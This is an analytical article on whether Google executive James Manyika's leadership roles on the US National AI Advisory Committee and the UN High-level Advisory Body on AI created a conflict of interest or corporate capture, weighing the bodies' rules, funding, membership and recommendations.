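# Criticisms of James Manyika's dual role as Google executive and public adviser on AI governance

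## Manyika's posts at Google and on public advisory bodies

James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, has also helped lead two public bodies that advised on artificial intelligence policy. He was vice chair of the US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) from 2022 to 2025, and he co-chaired the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in 2023 and 2024. These roles raise the question of whether an executive of a leading AI company should also lead bodies that advise governments on AI. Most published objections are to the bodies themselves or to industry's influence on AI policy in general, and hardly any critics have singled out Manyika. How far those objections apply to him depends a good deal on what his posts were and what they allowed him to do.

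### The record of his posts

Manyika was born in Zimbabwe and earned a doctorate in AI and robotics at Oxford. He then spent about 25 years at the consulting firm McKinsey, later heading its research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute. During those years he also sat on several US government boards, including President Obama's Global Development Council.

Google hired Manyika in January 2022 as its first senior vice president of technology and society, reporting to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A company spokesperson described the work as "shaping and sharing" Google's view of how technology affects society, the economy and the planet, according to NewsDay's *Manyika appointed Google first head of tech and society* (2022). That description makes the company's public position on AI part of his job. Manyika's own account had a different emphasis. "My job is not so much to monitor, but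 to work with our teams," he told a conference that December, so that Google built useful technology responsibly. Robison's *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating* (2022) also quoted him as saying that many in the field "embrace regulation". The US Department of Commerce had already named him vice chair of NAIAC in April 2022.

His job at Google grew a year later. In April 2023 the company moved its Brain team out of Google Research and merged it with DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis, to build its most capable general AI systems. Pichai and Hassabis announced in *Google DeepMind* that the rest of Google Research, which worked on algorithms, privacy, quantum computing, health, climate and responsible AI, would report to Manyika. When he joined NAIAC, he was something like the company's in-house thinker on technology and society. For the last two of his three years on the committee,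 he also ran a research division.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced the UN advisory body on 26 October 2023. The UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) listed Manyika with his Google title and country of birth, and marked nobody as chair. Manyika led the body with Carme Artigas, who was Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI when it was announced.

For about a year, Manyika held his Google job and both public posts at once. On 2 May 2024, the UN advisory body gave a presentation to NAIAC. The UN body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, lists the event among its consultations but does not name the speakers. That same month, NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) still listed Manyika as vice chair and again gave his Google title, a connection neither body hid.

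Manyika's posts on the UN advisory body and NAIAC have both ended. The UN body had a twelve-month mandate and released its final report on 19 September 2024, and his NAIAC term ran out in April 2025. The AI for Good Global Commission's biography of him, *Commissioner — James Manyika*, describes both roles in the past tense and gives his current title as President for Research, Labs, Technology & Society at Google and its parent company, Alphabet. His only new public advisory post is on that commission, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, launched in July 2026 with him among the founding members. Its co-chairs are Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce and President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, as Axios reported in *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026).

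### The US committee

Congress ordered the creation of NAIAC in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Under the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* section, the Secretary of Commerce sets up the committee after consulting six other senior officials, and appoints every member. The law also requires members to represent a broad range of expertise, including that of universities, "companies across diverse sectors", non-profit and civil society groups, and federal laboratories. Objecting to companies having any seats on NAIAC therefore means objecting to the statute.

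The statute mentions a chairperson but no vice chair. The vice chair's post comes from the *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter*, the September 2021 founding document from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the committee. Under the charter, the Secretary picks both leaders from among the members. Neither text reserves a leading role for industry or excludes industry from one, so critics can fairly treat the appointment of a Google executive as vice chair as the department's choice.

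Candidates came from public nominations. The call for nominations (NIST, 2021) barred registered federal lobbyists from serving in an individual capacity but allowed executives of the companies they lobby for to serve. The U.S. Department of Commerce then announced 27 members, with Miriam Vogel, head of the non-profit EqualAI, as chair.

Public money paid for the committee's work, which NIST estimated would cost about $300,000 a year plus one and a half staff posts. The estimate rose to about $750,000 and two posts when the department renewed the charter in September 2024, according to NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024). Members received travel expenses but no pay, so in practice they relied on their existing jobs for income.

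Under its charter, the committee works "solely as an advisory body" for the President and a White House office that coordinates federal AI programmes. It must report to the President and Congress at least once every three years, and nobody has to act on its recommendations. But any large AI company has a stake in the subjects it covers, which include the scale of American investment in AI research, the balance between regulatory and non-regulatory oversight, and who is responsible when an AI system breaks the law.

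On paper, the vice chair could do very little that an ordinary member could not. A federal official, not the chair, prepares and approves every agenda, calls or approves every meeting, attends all of them and can adjourn them. The chair is consulted about when to meet and must set up a subcommittee on AI in law enforcement. The vice chair stands in when the chair is away, and takes over for a time if the chair leaves. The committee as a whole makes recommendations. NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee DRAFT Agenda* (2025) covers a January 2025 meeting, one of the last of Manyika's term. It lists the federal official, the programme manager and Vogel to open the session, then allots the committee 50 minutes to deliberate and vote on its advice to the incoming Trump administration.

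The charter does not cover all the influence a vice chair can have. Committee leaders talk to officials between meetings, and colleagues may defer to them. The founding charter also set the vice chair's tenure at two years unless the Secretary changed it, and Manyika stayed for three. But a critic would need evidence from inside the committee to show that he steered NAIAC, because the vice chair's formal powers are not enough to prove it.

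NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page, last updated in July 2026, listed no upcoming meetings, and the names of current members were available only on request.

### The UN advisory body

Guterres convened the UN advisory body himself, without a treaty or a vote of member states, whereas NAIAC was based on an act of Congress. The UN body's rules are set out in one page of terms of reference, which the UN annexed to the body's reports. They provide for 38 members from governments, companies, civil society and universities, plus a member secretary. All of them serve in a personal capacity, as individual experts and not for their employers.

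Guterres chose the members from nominations by member states and a public call for candidates. The call went out in August 2023 and drew more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries, according to a slide presentation from the UN's AI Advisory Body. The UN's later web page puts the number of nominations at over 2,000. The UN's human rights office helped run the selection, but Guterres made the final choice, and he did not have to follow a list of required qualifications as detailed as the one in the American statute.

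The two bodies differ most in their funding. The UN advisory body drew on what its terms of reference call "extrabudgetary donor resources", meaning voluntary contributions outside the UN's regular budget. *Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a UN project document for a donor fund, budgets the first $357,581. It allots up to $264,263 to bring members to New York for a two-day meeting in December 2023, and up to $63,317 to support the drafting of the interim report, including the hire of one or more consultants. Donors were also to have their own advisory group, which would meet quarterly to hear updates and offer "strategic and technical advice" on the project. The document gives its highest risk rating to the damage that money from sources "not aligned with UN values" could do to the UN's reputation, and includes a promise to vet unknown funders.

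The body's role was to write reports. Under its terms of reference, it was to submit a first report by the end of 2023, with options for governing AI internationally, and a second by 31 August 2024, which might detail a new international agency. It was also to "fully respect" existing UN structures and "national, regional, and industry prerogatives" in AI governance. This deference to industry, which bears directly on the later complaints about corporate influence, was in the mandate before Manyika or anyone else took the chair.

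The powers of a co-chair are less clear than those of NAIAC's vice chair. The terms of reference provide for two co-chairs and an executive committee with a place for every stakeholder group, but they do not define the co-chairs' or the committee's duties. They have no equivalent of the American rule that puts a federal official in charge of the agenda.

A press conference that Guterres and several members held at Davos in January 2024 gives some evidence of what the role involved in practice. Artigas could not come, so Manyika presented the interim report. According to the UN transcript, he said the members had agreed that AI was an enormous opportunity, that it carried enormous risks, and that existing governance had gaps. When a Financial Times reporter asked what they had disagreed about, he answered first. He said members from the global South, who were hopeful about AI but feared exclusion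 from it, differed from those from the North. He also mentioned an early argument over whether to concentrate on present or long-term risks, which he said "didn't last very, very long". Other members spoke more briefly. This did not give him control over the report's text, but telling reporters what 39 experts agreed on, and which of their arguments were over, gave him some influence on how outsiders read the report. That is probably the clearest advantage a co-chair had over an ordinary member.

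He does not appear to have used it for special pleading on that occasion. He told the reporters that companies had made voluntary commitments, "although that's not enough".

Several other people also shaped the work of the UN's AI Advisory Body. Its secretariat sat in the office of the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, who was a member of the body, and by default that office had to clear all communications about it. Staff and consultants helped with drafts. Two other members, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the former Dutch member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, served as co-rapporteurs. The body stated at the front of its final report that the text represented a "majority consensus" and that no member had to endorse every point. These arrangements made it hard for any one person to dictate the outcome, but they also make it hard for outsiders to tell who shaped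 which passage, which weakens the claims of Manyika's defenders as much as those of his critics.

### The multistakeholder model

Both bodies seat company executives alongside officials, academics and campaigners, an arrangement usually called the multistakeholder model. It differs from ordinary diplomacy, in which only states have a seat, and from a purely scientific panel, in which members serve as researchers. At Davos, Guterres gave the basic reason for it when he called present methods and structures of government "ill-equipped, ill-prepared" for AI. Companies know things about the technology that governments do not, and they will have to carry out much of what governments decide.

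*Governing AI for Humanity* offers civil aviation as a model. Experts from industry and government develop safety standards together at the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, and states enforce them by restricting access to their markets. A plane that leaves New York can then land in Geneva without a new safety audit. On this view, it is as normal for a Google executive to sit on an AI panel as for an aircraft engineer to sit on an aviation panel, and his job at Google is part of the reason to invite him.

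Critics can appeal to the same model, because it is meant to balance the groups. The same report, written by a body Manyika co-chaired, warns that placing the governance of AI "in the hands of a few developers", or of the countries that host them, would be deeply unfair to everyone else. It also calls for safeguards against "capture by commercial or other interests" in a proposed global framework for AI training data.

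The model covers which groups should be represented, but not how many seats each should get or who should preside. At both NAIAC and the UN, Manyika shared the leadership with someone from outside the industry, a non-profit head at the former and a Spanish official at the latter. This is one way to keep a balance, but whether it is enough depends on how the other seats are divided and on what role one thinks a chair should play.

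The label does not guarantee any particular mix. The ITU commission also uses it, but brings together leaders from "government, business, and international institutions", according to the AI for Good Global Commission's *About Us* page. That description omits civil society. In an open letter in July 2026, more than 45 organisations and experts asked the ITU for strong representation of civil society and academia. The letter accompanied ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026).

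## Conflict of interest and the defence of serving in a personal capacity

A person has a conflict of interest when a private interest could sway how they carry out a public duty, whether or not it does. Manyika worked for Google while he advised the US President and the UN on AI, so he had a conflict if his advice could help or hurt the company.

A conflict of interest is different from bias, which is a leaning in judgement that people with no money at stake can also have, and from misconduct, which is the breach of a duty or rule. An adviser can have a conflict of interest and still judge fairly and break no rule, so the charge is less serious than it may sound.

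At Davos in January 2024, Manyika told reporters that the countries commenting on the UN advisory body's interim report did not want a "patchwork" of AI rules, and that companies and researchers felt the same. A company that sells its products worldwide saves money when the rules match across countries. But the UN body also wrote in its final report that small businesses in developing countries were worried about the cost of inconsistent standards. So Google had an interest in the position, and there were also good public reasons to hold it. Nobody can tell from the position alone which of these moved Manyika. Conflict-of-interest rules therefore look at people's interests, which outsiders can check much more easily than their motives.

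Kahn (2022), in *Google launches $25 million A.I. sustainability effort with UN*, described Manyika as a techno-optimist at heart who thought people passed quickly over AI's benefits and dwelt on its dangers. If that is a bias, he may well have had it before he joined Google, and a declaration of interests would not reveal it.

### Critics who name Manyika

No established publication appears to have published criticism of Manyika, by name, for combining his Google job with his public roles. Some machine-written profiles online mention "critics" of the arrangement, but they neither name nor quote any, so they are not evidence that anyone made the complaint.

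Critics have also named Manyika for other reasons. Futurism's *Bad things could happen* grouped him with Silicon Valley executives who promote AI while warning of catastrophe. In May 2023 he had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and he later praised the technology in an interview.

That interview was for an August 2023 Washington Post profile in which De Vynck also quoted several critics of Google. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Sydney and a former visiting researcher at Google, said the company's motto "bold and responsible", which Manyika had helped to devise, "just sounds like a slogan". Tamara Kneese of the non-profit Data & Society said that big technology companies were calling for regulation while shipping products "with little to no oversight". Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed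 from its AI ethics team, said the company had lost much of the benefit of the doubt. De Vynck mentioned the NAIAC post among the "stunning number of high-powered boards" on which Manyika sat, but quoted nobody who objected to it.

In February 2025, about two months before his NAIAC term ended, Manyika and Demis Hassabis signed a Google blog post that accompanied a new version of the company's AI principles. It dropped a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together, including on national security. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International criticised Google for abandoning limits it had set for itself.

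Those organisations objected to Google's policy, not to the vice chair's seat on NAIAC. Still, the episode is probably the strongest evidence for critics of the dual role. NAIAC's remit included American leadership in AI and police use of facial recognition, and its vice chair was publicly defending his employer's looser rules on weapons and surveillance. NIST's charter for the committee requires members who mention their seat in personal statements to add that the views are their own, but it sets no limits on what they may write for an employer.

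The lack of a named critic does not make the objection to his dual role wrong.

### The objection, premise by premise

The objection has four premises:

- Google gains or loses by the rules on which these bodies advise.
- Google pays Manyika to advance and explain its position.
- A chair shapes a body's agenda and its text.
- Without a published declaration of interests or record of recusals, outsiders cannot check whether any of this affected the advice.

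Google has a stake in how it is regulated. Consulting.us' *McKinsey partner James Manyika joins Google as head of tech and society* noted that the company faced several antitrust lawsuits and tougher regulation. Its stake became more specific in July 2026, when Google's head of AI called on the United States to create an organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their public release, according to Boursorama's *Le patron de l'IA chez Google appelle à la création d'une autorité* (2026). Google builds such systems, so the difficulty of the tests and the choice of who runs them would affect its costs and launch dates.

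In Manyika's defence, NAIAC and the UN advisory body only gave advice. This limits the damage a conflict of interest can do, but governments may still follow the advice. Within days of the UN body's final report, heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. According to a later UN slide presentation, they used the compact to approve two of the body's proposals in principle: a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it.

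The evidence about Manyika's job is even stronger. De Vynck described the role as part ambassador and part internal strategist. As ambassador, Manyika took Google's message to academics, think tanks, journalists and government officials. He and Kent Walker, the head of Google's lobbying and legal teams, had also been meeting politicians in the United States and abroad to discuss the growing demand for AI regulation. Walker called him "a very thoughtful external spokesperson for us". This was during Manyika's second year as NAIAC vice chair, so he was speaking to politicians about AI regulation for Google while helping to lead a committee that advised the President on the same subject.

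The other half of the job was to explain to Google's executives how their technology affected the wider world, and he also ran a research division. He was therefore more than a spokesperson, but he did not keep his public comments on AI separate from the company. Manyika (2024) published a commentary in Fortune under his Google title in the same month as the Davos press conference. In June 2026, a month before he joined the ITU commission, Nuwer (2026) interviewed him as a Google executive in *James Manyika* about resetting the relationship between government, universities and industrial science.

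There is much less evidence for the claim that a chair shapes the agenda and the text. A federal official controlled NAIAC's agenda. At the UN, no document defined the co-chairs' duties, and Manyika said at Davos that the members had split into working groups on opportunities, risks and governance. By one count, he said, they had held 400 meetings in just over two months. One person could hardly have steered all of that work. A co-chair may have more influence when somebody has to merge the groups' work into a single text.

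The UN body's terms of reference contain no rule on declaring interests or on recusal. The UN named Manyika's employer when it announced the members, but the membership list in the final report gives only names, so the list does not show that one of the co-chairs worked for Google.

Besides his job title, a proper declaration would have listed any shares in Alphabet, any continuing financial ties to McKinsey, where he is a senior partner emeritus, and his other relevant roles. Schmidt Sciences' *James Manyika*, for example, lists him as co-chair of AI2050, a programme that funds AI researchers. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, co-founded the philanthropy behind it. None of these ties is improper, and some may not matter, but a declaration would let other people judge whether they do.

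Google's stake and Manyika's job are enough to establish a conflict of interest under the ordinary definition. How serious it was depends mostly on how much power he had as a chair, which is the premise with the least evidence.

### Expert or representative: the American rules

American law distinguishes between advisers who speak for themselves and those who speak for an interest. NIST's 2021 charter, in force when Manyika joined NAIAC, applied this distinction to members from outside government. Members whom the Commerce Department chose for their own expertise would serve as "special government employees", in effect part-time public servants, while those who sat on behalf of a specific interest, such as an industry, would serve as "representatives".

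Under the 2024 charter, special government employees fall under conflict-of-interest law, complete ethics training and file a financial disclosure report every year. Ethics officials can read the report, but it is not public. The charter places none of these duties on representatives, presumably because people expect them to argue for a side.

Both charters leave it to the federal official in charge of the committee to tell each member their status, so neither establishes which one Manyika had. The U.S. Department of Commerce called its first 27 appointees "experts", which may suggest they were special government employees, but the department could use that word for anyone in a press release.

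If Manyika served on NAIAC as a special government employee, he owed the government his own judgement, and ethics officials had a record of his financial interests. If he served as a representative, he was free to argue for the industry but could not claim to have served as an independent individual. The public would not have seen a declaration in either case.

The stricter status would not have led to many recusals either. The charter counts a quorum only from members "not having a conflict of interest in the matter", so its drafters expected some members to have conflicts, but it does not specify what those members must do. Federal ethics regulations also allow special government employees on advisory committees to take part in general policy questions that affect their employer only as one of a class of companies. Most advice on national AI policy concerns questions of this kind.

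### The defences

The UN's main defence is that Manyika did not represent Google, because all the members served in a personal capacity. The final report adds that its wording does not imply endorsement by the members' employers.

The personal-capacity rule meant that Google had no standing to instruct Manyika as a foreign ministry instructs a diplomat, and that nobody can cite the report as Google's position. But the rule determines only whom a member speaks for. Manyika still worked for Google and reported to its chief executive. A judge also sits as an individual, but must still stand aside from a case involving a company whose shares she owns. The majority-consensus rule limited any one member's power, but it also hid who had pushed for what.

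At Davos, UN officials and members of the body defended its independence. Manyika said that Guterres's only instruction to them was "to be independent, to be ambitious, to be bold", and that he never felt the discussions were politicised. Guterres said that people had argued from their own ideas, not from the programme or interest of any entity. Hiroaki Kitano, Sony's chief technology officer, described the interim report as "our independent view".

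These accounts deserve some weight because the speakers had taken part in the work or commissioned it, but they have limits. Guterres said in the same answer that he had interacted with the group only twice. Kitano was himself a company executive, so the objection to Manyika would also apply to him. The discussion of politicisation began with a Politico reporter's question about China and other autocratic governments. Guterres was mainly explaining why members had not acted as national delegates, which is a separate issue from whether executives had acted in their companies' interests.

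Manyika also presented the members' overlapping posts as a strength. He urged the reporters to look at their backgrounds, saying that Artigas had led negotiations on AI in the EU and that he himself was vice chair of the committee "that advises the US President". He argued that the UN body's views were therefore not separate from discussions elsewhere. He did not mention Google in this account. Such overlap helps governments coordinate, but it also makes the bodies weaker checks on one another, since people who sit on both can carry a mistake or slant from one to the other.

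Manyika's most recent statements are about regulation in general. In October 2026 he told Bloomberg that AI was too important not to regulate and that industry, government and society shared responsibility for overseeing it, according to Kanchwala's *We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate*. He also said that "capability development should not outrun our ability to manage risks and complexities."

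This is a reason to include companies in the discussions, but it does not explain why a company executive should help lead them, and he was not talking about his own roles. Support for regulation does not remove the conflict either. A company can sincerely want rules and still care very much which rules it gets, as Google's proposal for a testing body shows. A general statement of principle also cannot answer Kneese's 2023 complaint about companies that call for regulation while rushing out products.

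### Google's money around the UN

Google has twice used UN occasions to announce spending on AI for social purposes. In September 2022, as the UN General Assembly opened in New York, Manyika presented a $25 million commitment to help non-governmental groups use AI towards the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets on issues such as poverty, health and climate. According to Kahn, Google would also lend the chosen groups engineers and researchers for up to six months. Manyika had been vice chair of NAIAC for about five months and did not yet have a UN post.

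The other announcement was more closely connected to his UN work. In September 2024, within days of the UN advisory body's final report, Sundar Pichai announced a $120 million "global AI Opportunity Fund" for AI education and training. He announced it during the UN's Summit of the Future, at an event that the office of the UN's technology envoy had convened. The same office housed the advisory body's secretariat.

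Neither sum was a payment to the UN or to the advisory body. The body's final report lists its donors as eleven governments, the European Union, the Omidyar Network Fund and an organisation of French-speaking countries, and Google is not among them. This is decent evidence against the suspicion that the company paid for its executive's seat, and no source connects either announcement to anything the body recommended. But the announcements do show that Google had a continuing relationship with the UN, and gained some goodwill from it, while one of its executives was advising the Secretary-General, which an adviser would normally mention in a declaration of interests.

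### A worked example: the global fund for AI

One of the UN body's recommendations shows how the conflict could have worked in practice. The members proposed a global fund for AI to help countries that cannot afford the computing power, data and models they need. The fund would take money and contributions in kind "from public and private sources". Companies could contribute training programmes, computing power, models and curated data, which the fund would make available below the market price. Its board would include members from the private sector.

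Google could supply nearly everything on that list. It sells cloud computing, trains AI models and, as Pichai's announcement showed, pays to train people in AI. It could gain from the fund even if it gave its services away, because developers who learn on one company's systems often keep using those systems when they have to start paying. A seat on the board would give a contributor some say over what the fund bought or accepted.

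Google could have gained from the proposed fund, but the gain was uncertain and probably small beside the rest of its business. The members wrote that more computing power might not always be the answer, and they suggested a fairly modest fund that would support small and medium-sized models and adapt existing open-source ones. They called for independent oversight of the contributions. They also hoped that wider access would ease concerns about the power of "a handful of technology companies", which is not an obvious aim for a Google executive to pursue on the company's behalf. The fund did not follow automatically from the report. In the Global Digital Compact, governments only asked Guterres to develop voluntary ways of paying for AI training and capacity in poorer countries, taking the proposal into account and consulting "potential contributors".

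Even so, recusal makes sense for an item like this. Manyika would have told the other members that his employer could become a supplier. He would then have left the discussion of private contributions and board seats to Artigas, the other co-chair, who could have presided alone, and the report would have recorded his recusal. The members described how they worked without mentioning any such step.

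A wider recusal would have been impractical, because almost everything in a report on AI governance affects Google in some way, and a co-chair who withdrew from all those discussions could hardly have done the job. Even if the recusal had covered only the fund, members from other technology companies would have had to withdraw too, and they held much of the group's knowledge of what computing power costs. The body could have kept that knowledge by questioning them first and drafting the passage after they had left.

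## Corporate capture: who had a seat and what the bodies recommended

Corporate capture occurs when companies steer the policies that concern them away from the public interest and towards their own. A person can have a conflict of interest without acting on it, but a claim of capture is about results. To establish it, a critic would have to find advice that served technology companies at the public's expense and show that company influence produced it.

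### What counts as capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues apply a two-part test of this kind to American AI policy in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They define regulatory capture, the more common academic term, as a policy outcome against the public interest caused by industry influence through particular channels. A policy that companies wanted is not capture if it also benefits the public, nor is a bad policy that companies had no part in. Wei and colleagues regard some industry involvement as desirable because companies have technical knowledge that regulators lack.

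Early in 2024, researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 of the interviews, the experts named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials discuss. One expert complained that the attention paid to text and image generators let companies avoid questions about police, military and surveillance uses. Information management came up in nine interviews. Companies know far more about their systems than governments do, and they can withhold awkward facts or publicise flattering examples.

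A shared outlook is harder to detect because nobody has to apply pressure. In seven interviews, experts said that executives' technical reputation or social standing made policymakers more receptive to their views. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, where most participants represented the technology industry. Leach argues that the participants developed shared stories about what AI would do to society and used them to argue for some kinds of regulation and against others.

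An advisory body could be open to all these kinds of influence. Its members choose what to discuss, rely on insiders for facts about the technology, and spend a year or more working together. A co-chair from Google is well placed to influence them, which is a reason to look closely at what the body recommended but does not show that companies captured it.

The hardest part of the test is deciding what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts who named 14 goals for AI regulation. Most of them worried that industry would secure weak rules or none, whereas in the classic theory of capture large companies seek strict rules that keep out competitors. A critic who accepts both versions could describe almost any recommendation as capture, whether it called for more regulation or less. Most of the interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy, and Wei and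 colleagues cautioned against saying that it had while the debates continued.

Abeba Birhane, who sat on the UN advisory body with Manyika, studied capture more broadly with Angius and other colleagues in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). The team listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to "ethics washing", and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They concluded that policymakers and the public should treat capture as an emergency.

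However, the researchers counted tactics rather than results, and they state that they did not try to measure how far capture occurs. They also drew 25 of the 100 articles from a set they had gathered because it dealt with capture. The two readers of each article initially agreed on the exact mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 and settled the rest by discussion.

Manyika's public posts do not fit the list very well. One mechanism is involvement in developing law or policy "without legal mandate or authorisation", but he held both posts by official appointment. The category "conflicting involvement" fits better, although it is more or less another name for conflict of interest.

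### Counting the seats

Five of the 39 members on the UN's October 2023 list for its advisory body worked for technology companies: Manyika at Google, Mira Murati at OpenAI, Natasha Crampton at Microsoft, Hiroaki Kitano at Sony and Nazneen Rajani at Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Adding Ian Bremmer, whose Eurasia Group is a consultancy, makes six. The count is based on the job the UN listed for each person, so it leaves out people with industry ties who were listed under another role, such as Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer who appears as co-founder of a Cambridge research centre.

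Companies had about an eighth of the seats. Fifteen members worked at universities or research institutes, and most of the others came from governments and civil society. The final report lists the same 39 members. Companies had a larger share of the leadership, with one of the two co-chairs. Which share better reflects industry's influence depends on how much power a co-chair had.

By the same rule, companies had a much larger share of NAIAC. Twelve of the 27 members the Commerce Department announced in April 2022 worked for technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Nvidia and Anthropic. Another, Victoria Espinel, headed BSA, a software trade group. Counting her, industry was one seat short of a majority. If capture depended only on numbers, it would be more likely at NAIAC.

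### The UN body's recommendations

In the final report, the members of the UN body made seven recommendations:

- an independent scientific panel to report each year on what AI can do and what risks it carries
- a policy dialogue, twice a year, among governments and other interested groups
- an exchange for comparing AI standards and finding gaps in them
- a network of centres to train officials and give researchers access to computing power and data
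- a global fund for AI
- a framework for governing the data that developers use to train AI
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the rest

None of these proposals would place a binding duty on a company. Participants in the policy dialogue would report serious AI incidents voluntarily. Technology companies and civil society would both contribute to the dialogue and have a place in the standards exchange. The data framework would not create any new rights over data.

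The clause in the terms of reference about respecting industry's "prerogatives" also gives critics some support. It comes at the end of a paragraph about not duplicating the work of other forums, so it may have been mostly a promise not to interfere in others' work. Even so, a prerogative is a right held by virtue of one's position, and it is odd to recognise one for companies in the governance of their own products. But the clause is evidence of the UN's attitude to industry, not of anything the members did.

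Much of the final report is hard to reconcile with the claim that the body worked for the companies. The members wrote that the world could not leave AI to "the whims of markets alone", and that the concentration of decision-making in the AI sector "cannot be justified". They complained that compliance with AI principles often depended on goodwill, and they wanted the scientific panel to reduce the knowledge advantage that companies with expensive laboratories have over everyone else. If the panel gave governments an independent source of facts, it would weaken one of the channels of influence that Wei and colleagues describe.

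Strong language does little to constrain companies if no obligations follow from it. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026), a doctoral researcher at McMaster University, makes a version of this argument about the UN as a whole. McNeil argues that UN bodies condemn the concentration of AI in a few companies while promoting rapid AI adoption that depends on those companies' investment, chips and cloud services. A global fund that runs on donated computing power could deepen the dependence it is meant to reduce. McNeil adds that the advisory body's warnings about concentration were largely missing from the Global Digital Compact.

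This is probably the best argument that the UN's work on AI has favoured large companies, but it does not suggest that Manyika was the cause. McNeil traces the same approach back to 2019, four years before the advisory body existed, and attributes it to a belief that poorer countries need AI in order to develop. People can hold that belief without ties to a technology company. Governments also weakened the text on concentration in their negotiations, after the members had made their case.

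### Why the members did not propose an agency

The members' decision not to propose an international AI agency is the main test of whether company influence weakened their advice. Their terms of reference allowed them to recommend the "functions, form, and timelines" for one. In 2023, Guterres had floated a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. An AI agency with similar powers could have inspected the work of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, which each had an employee among the members.

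The members gave other reasons in the final report. They wrote that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of verification and enforcement, and that states had little desire for an expensive new organisation. They also limited themselves to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

There is good independent evidence that states were reluctant. *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024) reported on a confidential paper that the United States had circulated among governments at the UN that spring. In it, American officials called any proposals for new AI panels, funds or mechanisms "premature". They objected even to the scientific panel, saying its members might struggle to reach consensus. UN agencies were also protecting their own roles. According to diplomats, the ITU and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, argued that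 they already did much of what the UN's technology envoy was proposing.

Opposition also came from outside government. In *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Kerry (2024) responded to a leaked version of the final report. Kerry argued that the UN should concentrate on giving more countries access to AI rather than build a superstructure over the networks already forming around AI policy and safety.

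According to Lynch, the American paper was a response to proposals the members had presented to governments on 25 March 2024. The members had already conceded that an agency on the nuclear model would be premature, so they cannot have been giving way to that paper. They may have anticipated the reaction, since they had been consulting governments for months.

In March the members asked for $10 billion to start the global fund, but the draft of the Global Digital Compact then under negotiation gave a figure of $100 million. Companies that hoped to supply the fund would have preferred the larger sum, so governments were holding the UN back on a proposal that might have benefited Google.

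The members of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI did not clearly soften their language on enforcement between their two reports either. In the *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, from December 2023, they wrote that AI projects should put community interests first and take early advice from people outside the technical world. They also said they could not rule out a need for legally binding norms and enforcement at the global level. In the final report, they wrote that a global mechanism might eventually become "essential" to formalise red lines. They set out functions for a future agency, such as verifying that states and companies meet their obligations and investigating incidents, and suggested events that might justify creating one, including the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control. They warned that if governments waited for a threat to appear, their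 response might come too late.

The later report is, if anything, more detailed on enforcement, though it still puts off the decision. It would probably be vaguer if company members had spent 2024 weakening the text, so the reluctance of states seems the better explanation for the missing agency. Companies also lobby governments and may have partly shaped the American position. But Lynch reported no such link, and that influence would have reached Washington whether or not a Google executive co-chaired a UN panel.

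### NAIAC's recommendations

In its first annual report, published in May 2023, NAIAC urged the government to promote the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST had issued that January to help organisations find and reduce the dangers of their AI systems. It also recommended shared computing power and data for academic researchers, more training for workers, and senior officials responsible for AI.

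A voluntary guide suits companies better than a binding law, so this advice is consistent with the weak regulation that Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared. But Congress had ordered NIST to write the guide and the administration was already promoting it, so the committee would probably have backed it even without any company employees as members. The shared computing power would have helped university researchers who cannot afford their own, although cloud companies such as Google might also have sold some of it.

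Some members thought the report did not go far enough. In a separate statement included in it, they asked for a firmer grounding in people's rights, along the lines of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights that the White House had published in October 2022. Under a risk framework, an organisation mostly assesses and manages its own systems, whereas rights give the people affected by those systems a claim they can assert against the organisation.

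The statement shows that the committee disagreed about how much to ask of companies, and that the members who wanted more did not win over the whole committee. That is consistent with industry influence, but also with an ordinary difference of opinion, since many people outside industry favour risk-based regulation. NAIAC's readers could at least see the disagreement, which the UN body's majority-consensus rule would have hidden.

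### The dispute over the ITU commission

The argument over seats came up again in July 2026, when the ITU launched its commission. According to *Another Commission for Global AI Governance* (Munga, 2026), it has forty members from government, business and international organisations. Axios named several company leaders among them: Andy Jassy of Amazon, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Cohere co-founder Aidan Gomez. The government members include President Alar Karis of Estonia and policymakers from Kazakhstan, Namibia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Nigeria. Manyika is an ordinary member this time.

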